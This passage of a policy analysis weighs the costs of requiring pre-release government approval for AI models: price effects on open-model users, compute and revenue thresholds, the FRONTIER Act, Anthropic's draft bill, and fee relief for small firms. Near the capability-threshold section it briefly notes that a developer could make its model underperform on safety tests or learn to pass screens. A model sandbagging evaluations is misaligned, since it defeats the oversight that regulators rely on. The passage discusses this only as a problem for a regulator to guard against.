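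Harder work can justify the higher price. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that GPT-5 scored 88 per cent on a coding benchmark at a cost of $29.08, while the best open model on that leaderboard scored 74 per cent for about $1.30. A company might pay the difference if each failure took an engineer an hour to fix, but a student might only be able to afford the cheaper model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

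Open models are cheap partly because anyone can host them. In 2025 customers could buy GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft but could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 competing hosts (Nagle and Yue 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). Such close competition leaves hosts little margin to pay for an approval review. Developers may not want to pay for one either. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer, who publishes mainly for longer-term advantages. Compliance costs would increase that early loss.

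Approval could also delay access for people who depend on open models more than for everyone else. Nagle and Yue found that in the first half of 2025 an open model took about 13 weeks, on average, to match the best closed model on a test of graduate-level science. If the makers of the open model can only start catching up once the closed one is on sale, and each model needs a 90-day review, customers of the closed model would wait 90 days longer than before and users of the open one 180 days longer. Exempting the open model from review would cut its users' added wait to 90 days.

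### What users could save by switching

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much money users could save by choosing open models more often. They combined OpenRouter's prices and usage with scores from four benchmarks. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had a better and cheaper open alternative, then calculated the savings if all the users of those closed models switched. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but far fewer people used it.

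Switching to alternative models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the benchmark and on how Nagle and Yue chose the alternative. The median cut was 70.6 per cent, and average benchmark scores would have risen by about 14 per cent. OpenRouter handled less than 1 per cent of the market, so Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025, which gave possible savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of market size and savings gave a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

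These figures are best read as upper estimates because they account only for benchmark scores and price. A company may prefer a closed model because it is more reliable, the company's staff know it or the alternative comes from China. Rewriting and retesting a product for a new model also costs money. If those reasons are sound, part of the estimated saving is money that companies spend on something useful.

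Nagle and Yue also calculated that open-model users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if open models disappeared and these users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This figure is a better guide to the immediate harm if approval removed open models from the market, since most users had never taken up the larger saving. But it assumes that closed developers would not raise their prices once their cheapest competitors had gone. It also leaves out models that people run on their own computers and the products that downstream developers build by fine-tuning open models.

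The loss would probably be larger now. Open models handled about 21 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in Nagle and Yue's data. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a more recent snapshot by the investor Tunguz, puts their share at 69 per cent. If the loss grew in proportion, it would be more than three times the 2025 estimate, or about $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion, before allowing for growth in the market. This estimate is rough because OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily and may favour open ones more than other buyers do.

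### Who would lose most

Small businesses usually pay the posted price for tokens, so a price rise would affect them more than large ones, which can often negotiate discounts. But tokens may be a minor part of what small businesses spend on AI. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, reports that the large fixed costs of AI drive firms' decisions about automation. If a dental practice has to spend $20,000 to connect a model to its booking system, a $100 rise in its yearly token bill is unlikely to affect whether it goes ahead.

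A researcher with a fixed grant has less room to adjust. In the five-seller example, $5,000 buys 2 billion tokens before approval and about 1.5 billion afterwards, so an experiment has to shrink by nearly a quarter. Most customers can use an older model while the newest one awaits approval, but a researcher studying the newest model's faults needs that model.

Public services often take months to buy anything, so a 90-day review might delay a school or hospital very little. A higher price could matter more, because a city with a fixed budget for translating letters to residents would translate fewer of them.

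Speakers of less common languages gain a lot from new models, because older ones often work badly in their languages. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most speak languages with little training data, used AI less even after accounting for income and internet access. Use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026, partly because models had become better at Asian languages, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). A Lao speaker would lose more from a delay to the next such improvement than an English speaker, whose current model already works well.

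The regulator's tests could make this worse. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, so the regulator would have a good safety reason to test every language the developer supports. But if that cost $50,000 per language, a developer that earned $30,000 a year from Lao speakers might stop supporting Lao. The government could avoid this by paying for the tests or by letting the developer reuse the results for later versions.

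People in poorer countries already use AI much less than people in richer ones. Microsoft measures the share of working-age people who use AI, and divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for late 2025, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives those for the second quarter of 2026.

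| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

The gap is growing in percentage points, but throughout the period people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. A UN panel warned in mid-2026 that such uneven adoption could worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, as it describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse. Many of those people use the free version, so if costs rose, they might face tighter limits on use.

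Income explains part of the gap. Anthropic found that use of its Claude models per person was about 0.7 per cent higher in a country with 1 per cent higher income per head. At that rate, people in a country with half the income per head of another would use Claude about 38 per cent less. Strauss (2026) used Anthropic's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* to argue that income does not explain the differences in use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

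Either way, the figure cannot be used to predict the effect of a price rise, because richer countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they would need to use AI at all. A US approval requirement would not immediately affect them. The people most exposed to a price rise are those who have a connection and a little money, and who rely on a free or very cheap model.

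The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most from affordable "small AI", built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages. They could develop such AI with little trouble if small and modified models were exempt from approval. If each adaptation needed its own approval, a company in Malawi could face costs as high as an American company's for a product with a few thousand customers. Open models may already be helping such companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but warns that evidence of open models' economic effects is still limited.

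Countries without their own developers would also have no say in a foreign regulator's decisions, but they could benefit from its work. Many smaller countries already rely partly on American or European reviews of medicines because they cannot afford to repeat them. A published safety review of a model could help them in the same way, if the developer was allowed to sell the model in those countries.

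### Who gets a new model first

Under staged release, whoever chooses the first users also decides who benefits first. In 2026 the first users were mostly large American organisations. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the government's role in choosing "trusted partners" made participation a competitive advantage, and that the restrictions left foreign users unsure whether they could rely on access to American models.

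Giving some users early access also benefits other people. If engineers at a power company use a new model to find and fix flaws in common software, everyone who runs that software becomes safer, even if they never use the model. But if a large law firm gets a better drafting tool three months early, the firm and its clients keep most of the gain, and a smaller competitor may lose work. There is a good case for giving cyber defenders early access, but a much weaker one for giving large customers a head start in ordinary business.

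Even a short head start can be valuable because models become outdated quickly. On OpenRouter, the typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its first month on sale. A 90-day partners-only period could therefore cover most of the time when a model is most useful relative to its rivals. By the time a small firm got access, the partners might already be testing the next model. A regulator could limit this advantage by keeping the first stage short and reserving places for universities, small firms and foreign public bodies.

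### Would people trust an approved model more?

Supporters of approval can argue that it would widen access, because a hospital or school that cannot judge a model's safety might buy one that a regulator had checked. Nagle and Yue's results give this some support. Open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores, so something other than price or benchmark scores was discouraging buyers. Customers on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of text, so technical obstacles are less likely to explain the whole difference.

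If distrust explains much of it, approval could help little-known developers and save their customers a lot of money. But Nagle and Yue could not separate distrust from habit, brand loyalty or wariness of foreign models.

In the five-seller example, a modest gain in trust would make a large difference to price and use. If approval attracted 10 per cent more demand at every price, a fourth seller could cover its costs, the price would fall from $3.25 to $2.80, and total use would reach 79 trillion tokens, more than before approval. Existing customers would still pay 12 per cent more than they used to, so they would bear part of the cost of reassuring new customers.

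Approval probably would not attract that many. The World Bank lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles to adoption, and MIT FutureTech points to fixed costs. Approval would remove few of these. There is also no simple relationship between strict rules and adoption. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly half of working-age people in France and Ireland used AI, compared with 33 per cent in the United States, although the EU regulates AI more heavily. But the highest rates were in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, at 70 and 64 per cent, and none of these five countries required FDA-style approval.

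Hospitals may be the best case for the argument, since they are used to buying approved products. But they trust an approved drug partly because the FDA has checked that it works, and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that brought together experts on AI and the FDA, notes that there is no agreement on what would count as efficacy for AI. A review that covered only weapons and cyberattacks would not show doctors whether a model summarises patient records correctly. Testing that as well would make approval more persuasive but also more expensive.

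AI also has few equivalents of the doctors and insurers who help police the market for medicines. A school might still hesitate to use an approved model if its insurer would not cover mistakes or its teachers had no training.

### One review for many products

One thorough review of a foundation model, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, might spare many downstream developers from running the same tests.

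How much a review saves depends on how many downstream developers would otherwise have done the testing themselves. Suppose a review costs $10 million and spares each developer $20,000 of testing. With 500 such developers, the savings just cover the cost, and with 5,000 they come to $100 million. A developer that would never have run the tests saves nothing, although its customers may be safer. If the regulator required a new review for every product, there would be no saving.

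The AI Now Institute doubts that a review of the base model could cover most of what needs checking. It argues that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because a regulator can check a product against a definite use. If a housing office used a program to draft letters, a central review could establish whether the underlying model helps people build weapons, which the office would never test. The office would still have to check whether the letters describe tenants' rights correctly, because the central review could not establish that.

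Downstream developers might get much of the benefit of approval even if regulators had no power to block a model's release. The AI Now Institute considers clear documentation of base models, including their training data, the minimum that people need to evaluate the products built on them. A rule requiring the original developer to publish its documentation and test results would provide this with much less delay than approval. Approval would add more for risks that downstream developers cannot test well themselves, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

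### Avoiding a sudden ban

Approval might preserve access by preventing a serious disaster that could lead a government to ban new models or withdraw existing ones. The benefit is hard to estimate because nobody knows how likely such a disaster is, or how much current tests would reduce the risk. But we can work out how often approval would have to succeed.

Suppose users' losses are proportional to how far they are behind the newest technology, and that they could catch up immediately after a ban on new models ended. A 90-day review would keep them about a quarter of a year behind all the time, while a two-year ban would keep them one year behind on average. The ban would therefore cause the same loss as eight years of 90-day reviews. Counting only access, a 90-day review would have to prevent one such ban every eight years to offset its own delays, and a 30-day review one about every 24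 years.

If many people would otherwise have died, preventing the disaster would matter far more than preventing the ban, so this comparison understates the case for an effective review. The government would also have to respect the review, since official testing before launch did not keep Fable on the market. Users would be better protected from sudden withdrawals if the law said what evidence the government needed to reverse an approval.

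## Which developers should be exempt, and where should the line fall?

Exempting small developers could spare them most of the costs of approval, but a small developer can still make a dangerous model. A company's revenue and spending are a fairly good guide to whether it can afford a review, but the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to whether the model needs one. A workable law would probably exempt most small firms based on their finances and use a cheap test to find the few whose models are dangerous.

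### What current laws and bills require

Legislators have drawn many such lines, but almost always to decide which developers must disclose information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice. All nine include a published safety plan, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. The strictest state bills failed, and those that became law stay close to what large developers already do.

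| Law or proposal | Coverage | Main duties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, plus others that the European Commission designates | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety plans and reports, report incidents | No |
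| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same lines as California's | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties in two higher tiers | Publish reports, with outside audits in the higher tiers | No, but emergency orders could stop a model |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also pass a revenue or spending test | Test models, publish results, engage an outside evaluator | No, but it lists ways to block a model |
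| Executive Order 14409 | Models that reach a classified level of cyber ability | None, since review is voluntary | No |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill (2024) | Systems sorted into tiers by capability | Get a permit for systems of high concern | Yes |

Only the model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have created FDA-style approval. Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB* that a new federal agency would have judged each permit application as a whole, with a fast track for suitable uses.

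Among the current bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House, comes closest to FDA-style approval. Developers could release a model without prior approval, but the commerce secretary could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days under a final order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July.

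Congress could not safely copy a threshold from a disclosure law into an approval law. A start-up that crosses California's compute threshold by mistake has to write some reports, but under the earlier example of approval, it would have to pay $10 million and wait 90 days. This heavier burden is a reason to cover fewer developers, and it also gives developers a stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

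### Why a fixed compute line errs in both directions

Legislators like compute thresholds because developers can predict how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and because very large runs need expensive data centres. But a fixed threshold covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper, and misses a growing number of dangerous models as better training methods reduce the compute needed to build them.

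The price of computing falls fairly slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year as it did the year before. Training methods improve much faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and compared models' scores with their training compute. Their estimate implies that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

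The table combines the two rates. The assumptions are that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $1.50 an hour. The table covers only the final training run and excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for the same ability | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Cost of training a model with that ability | $104 million | $13 million | $1.7 million |
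| Cost of a run that reaches 10^26 FLOP | $104 million | $80 million | $62 million |
| Cost of a run that reaches 10^25 FLOP | $10.4 million | $8.0 million | $6.2 million |

No single compute threshold can both exempt small developers and keep covering dangerous models, because the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Within two years, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. Lowering an American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would therefore make up for only about 15 months of progress. To keep covering the same ability, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which after two years would cover developers that had spent $1.7 million on a training run.

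Critics of compute thresholds sometimes confuse the two errors. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, an investor's case against California's earlier bill, Midha argued that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon bring many more models above a fixed line. Cheaper computing does have that effect. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so they move models below the line unless the developer uses the saved compute to train a bigger model. Many developers do, and training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

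The sixfold rate is also uncertain, since the same report cites a range of two to six times a year. At a threefold rate, the number of operations needed for a given model would take about 25 months to fall from 10^26 to 10^25, and at a twofold rate about 40 months.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that help at any scale contributed only about 2.6. A developer with a $1.7 million budget might therefore be unable to match a model that cost $104 million two years earlier. Leading developers also keep many of their best methods secret.

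Still, some of the strongest models already fall below the American line. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic clarified that this figure includes the training that follows a model's main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that the largest models, such as Fable, may still have used more.

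A single model above the threshold would make Anthropic a covered developer, but many duties would not apply to its other models. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the required safety framework must cover only models above 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He supports a 10^25 threshold, even though he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most developers and therefore expects that threshold to affect it more.

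A regulator also needs permission to move a threshold in the right direction. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the American threshold every two years and account for better algorithms, but it would allow them only to raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, recommends letting officials lower it instead.

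### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

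Sacks was right about the compute threshold on its own. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, many venture-funded start-ups could already pay for one, and more will be able to each year. But Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the company's June framework, and most start-ups would not meet that framework's financial test of $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

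Some well-funded start-ups might meet the threshold. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars. Including them would hurt competition, but they are only a small part of Silicon Valley.

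Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

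*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Cimino's response. Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also wanted a safeguard against abuse. He said that the company would revise the section on state laws, and that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law.

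Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a bill can cover too many companies and still require too little of the dangerous ones. But even a start-up that Anthropic's draft covered would not have needed permission to release a model.

### Regulating companies by their size

California added a revenue test to protect small firms. SB 53 had relied on compute alone until July 2025, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) amended it to cover only developers with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. According to the committee's later analysis, by September legislators had raised the figure to $500 million for the heavier duties and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it exempted start-ups and smaller companies that were less likely to develop powerful models.

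Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in their 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment. They would decide whom to regulate mainly by features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing. The rules would largely cover the company's procedures and activities, with a smaller role for rules on particular models or uses.

Regulating developers by company size solves two problems with compute thresholds. A large company could not escape the rules by training a strong model efficiently, so the rules could cover the Claude models that used less than 10^26 FLOP. A small company could train or modify a model without first calculating whether it had crossed a compute threshold. An approval law could likewise require review of every new frontier model from a company above a certain size.

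The weakness of a company-based rule is that it would exempt a small firm with a dangerous model until the firm grew. A small firm might make such a model by using better training methods, building on a large open-weight model or specialising in something hazardous, such as designing viruses. The risk is modest while dangerous models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, but the table above suggests that the cost may not stay that high.

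Financial thresholds also go out of date. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion spending threshold would probably have exempted Anthropic in 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers. A company equally close to the frontier today would spend many times that amount, so the threshold suits 2026 better than it would have suited 2023. If training becomes much cheaper, the threshold could become too high again.

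The choice between "and" and "or" matters as much as the figures. The FRONTIER Act combines two financial conditions, measured over three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would fall into the top tier. It also praises the bill for closing a gap in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier draft by the same sponsors that would have placed no duties on a rich laboratory without revenue. The new bill covers every developer above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue. But because the higher tiers require both conditions, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still have only the lightest duties. Anthropic's framework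 avoids this by covering a company that meets either its revenue or its spending test.

A sharp financial threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose approval becomes compulsory at $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company keeps 60 cents of every dollar after running costs. Just below the threshold, it makes $300 million in profit. Just above it, a 90-day review would remove about a quarter of that profit and the tests would cost another $10 million, leaving about $215 million. The company would need about $690 million in revenue to make $300 million again. Legislators could soften this effect by increasing the duties gradually, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers do for disclosure and audits.

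Federal law could also stop states from covering the firms it exempts. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the earlier draft might override three states' frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers in relation to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. If the Act exempted a small developer that turned out to be dangerous, a state would have less power to regulate it.

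### Counting users

A line based on the number of users makes sense for harms that grow with a product's reach, such as bad medical advice or chatbots that encourage delusions. In a separate draft statute, Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. The EU AI Act uses reach as one reason to designate a model below its compute threshold. It presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

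The number of users is a poor test of whether a model should need approval before release, because a new model has no users yet. A regulator could count the developer's existing customers instead, but this would miss a newcomer whose product spread quickly, or a model that helped a single user build a weapon. Nobody can reliably count the users of open-weight models, either.

An exemption based on the number of users would suit a review that began after release. A small developer could launch a model and pay for a fuller review only if it became popular. For ordinary consumer harms, this would keep the cost of entry low without permanently exempting successful products.

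### Exemptions for open models and research

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for other general-purpose models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

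This arrangement spares many small and non-profit developers some paperwork. Exempting developers from approval on the same terms would be much riskier, because a developer that expected a refusal could publish the weights to avoid review. Limiting the exemption to models no more dangerous than those already available would remove most of the incentive to do so.

An exemption for research is easier to justify. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving an outsider a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A university could therefore have its model tested without first publishing a transparency report. An approval law could include the same exception, as long as the outsiders kept the weights secure and did not use the model commercially.

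### Measuring capability directly

A line based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely than any of the others. The June 2026 executive order takes this approach with its classified test of cyber abilities. Anthropic (2026) suggests moving towards a capability threshold over time, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

The main drawback is that a developer has to test a model to find out whether it needs further testing, and may have spent its whole budget by then. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. She points to export controls, for which the government published limits such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI regulator could similarly publish a rough screen and keep the detailed tests confidential.

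Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in that stage even when a developer uses no more computing power. But Kaplan notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

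A combined benchmark score would reflect the effects of the later training. On Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which uses the kind of scale that Ho and colleagues developed, the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A regulator could require review only for models within 0.6 units of the best one. The line would rise as the best models improved, and most small developers would stay below it. But an overall score could miss a specialised danger. A small model trained mostly on biology might do badly at law and programming and still give useful help with a pathogen.

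A developer could also deliberately make its model perform badly in tests, or stop testing before finding a dangerous ability. The regulator would have to repeat some tests and punish false reports. This would cost less than reviewing every model in full but would still require expert staff.

### How developers could avoid the line

A large company could try to put each model in a separate subsidiary so that no subsidiary reached the revenue limit. Most laws prevent this by counting affiliates together. The FRONTIER Act does so, but its definition of affiliates refers only to companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might read it more broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before that phrase.

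Counting affiliates' revenue would miss a large company that funds a start-up, rents it computers and takes most of the profit without controlling it. But if the law counted every investor's revenue, many real start-ups would lose their exemption as soon as a technology company bought a small stake. A test based on who controls the model's development and who receives most of the income from the model would be fairer but harder to apply.

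A developer would lose very little by staying just below a compute limit. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer that used 10 per cent less computing could make up the lost ability in about three weeks, and one that used half as much could do so in less than five months. A developer could also let its model use more computing for each answer, which can improve results without further training.

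The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for both the original training run and later changes, so a developer could not avoid the 10^26 FLOP threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 and treating the rest as a separate project. But the wording leaves some doubt about whether downstream developers must also count the original run. If a start-up spent $300 adapting an open-weight model that someone else had trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the combined total would be above the threshold. Congress should make clear that the start-up has to count only its own computing, unless it works for the original developer or was set up to avoid the rule.

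Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, is the hardest method to control. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities without most of the computing that produced them. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token writes 100 billion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the EU's threshold. The European Commission's guidelines count computing used to generate training data, but counting it in this case would make almost no difference.

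The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This threshold was a sensible attempt to spare small projects, but a fixed dollar limit will miss more models as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's framework would have developers report attempts to copy their models by distillation. These reports might help a regulator find the copies, but a developer could also use them against ordinary competitors.

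A rule that covered every distilled model would be too broad. Many small developers use text from larger models for harmless purposes, such as teaching a program to sort customer complaints. It would make more sense to base the rule on whether the new model has dangerous abilities, whatever text its developer used.

### A combined line

A financial line and a capability screen would work best together, because they offset some of each other's faults and no single line works well enough alone. Large companies would need approval for each new frontier model, whatever its training compute. Small firms, defined here as firms below both of Anthropic's financial limits, would be exempt unless a model did badly on a short set of safety tests or the regulator had other evidence that it was dangerous.

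Even the screen should have a lower limit, or it would cover every hobbyist. A compute threshold could set that limit, because crossing it would have little consequence. At 10^24 FLOP, the screen would start at training runs that cost about $1 million today. The regulator would need the power to lower the threshold and to examine an unusual model below it, as the European Commission can.

Suppose small firms release 200 models a year above that limit. If the screen costs $10,000 per model, they would spend $2 million. Full reviews of all 200 at $1 million each would cost $200 million. If only five models needed full review after the screen, the total would be $7 million, and the other 195 could go on sale almost immediately.

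This arrangement would depend on how well the screen worked. Public benchmarks can miss dangers that skilled attackers would find, and developers may learn to pass the tests. A regulator could reduce the problem by changing them often and checking a random sample of models more thoroughly. Some dangerous models would still get through, but exempting all small firms would let through both those models and the ones the screen could have caught.

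Each of the five firms would have to get through a full review with far less money than the large companies, and at least one of them might have been picked out by mistake.

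## How could review be made cheaper for small developers who are covered?

Even with good exemptions, a few small developers would still need review. A regulator could make it cheaper for them by getting someone else to pay for part of the work or by asking for less new evidence. The first approach costs public money or raises other firms' fees, and the second can put users at risk.

### Reduced fees and advice

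The FDA cuts most device fees by three-quarters for firms with yearly sales of up to $100 million, and waives the fee for the first full application from a firm with sales of up to $30 million. The discount saves about $478,000 on a Class III application, less than 1 per cent of what Sertkaya and colleagues estimated such a device costs to develop.

Discounts for small developers need not cost taxpayers anything if larger applicants pay more. In the earlier example, an AI regulator charged 20 applicants $2.5 million each. If five of them were small and paid a quarter of the standard fee, the regulator could raise the same total by charging the other 15 about $3.1 million each and the small firms about $770,000 each.

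The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews medicines for the EU, opened an office for small and medium-sized firms in 2005. *Key achievements of the EMA's SME regulation* (Enes, 2020) lists the advice, training and better terms it gives them. A small firm pays 10 per cent of the usual fee for scientific advice on its studies, and can put off the application fee until 45 days after the decision. If the firm followed the advice and still failed, the agency may waive the application fee. The EMA's relief for small firms was about €21 million in 2019, or roughly €11,000 for each registered firm. Similar terms would help an AI developer with only one model, because it would pay little before it could sell anything and lose less if the regulator refused.

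The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that approval rates for small applicants at the EMA rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020. The figures are correct and come from EMA's *Success rate for marketing authorisation applications from SMEs doubles*, but they are based on very few applications each year. The table adds earlier figures from a news report, *Incentives help biotech SMEs to greater success in drug approvals*, and later ones from EMA's *2024 SME office annual report* and the office's anniversary report, EMA (2026).

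| Period | Small firms' applications with an outcome | Recommended for approval | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | Not given | Not given | 49% |
| 2011–2014 | Not given | Not given | 62% |
| 2016 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 2017 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| 2018 | 23 | 13 | 57% |
| 2019 | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| 2020 | About 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 2024 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 2021–2025 | Not given | Not given | 64% |

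The office probably did not cause most of the rise. It had already been open for 11 years by 2016, and its support barely changed afterwards. Fee relief stayed between €18 million and €21 million a year from 2016 to 2019, and small firms' requests for scientific advice rose from 177 to 185.

The starting year, 2016, was also unusually bad. If every application had a 62 per cent chance of success, as in 2011–2014, luck alone would produce a year as bad as 2016 about one time in seven, but a year as good as 2020 only about one time in 80. So there may have been a real improvement, but it did not last, since the rate for 2021–2025 was back to 64 per cent.

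The advice may also have shortened the pauses in the EMA's reviews while companies answer its questions. For small firms whose applications succeeded, these pauses fell from an average of 279 days in 2016 to 178 in 2019, close to the average of 168 for all successful applicants. Better-prepared applications would have this effect, but so would a change in the kinds of medicine that small firms submitted. Nobody has compared similar firms with and without the office's help. An AI regulator could make that comparison by choosing firms by lottery whenever more asked for advice than it could help.

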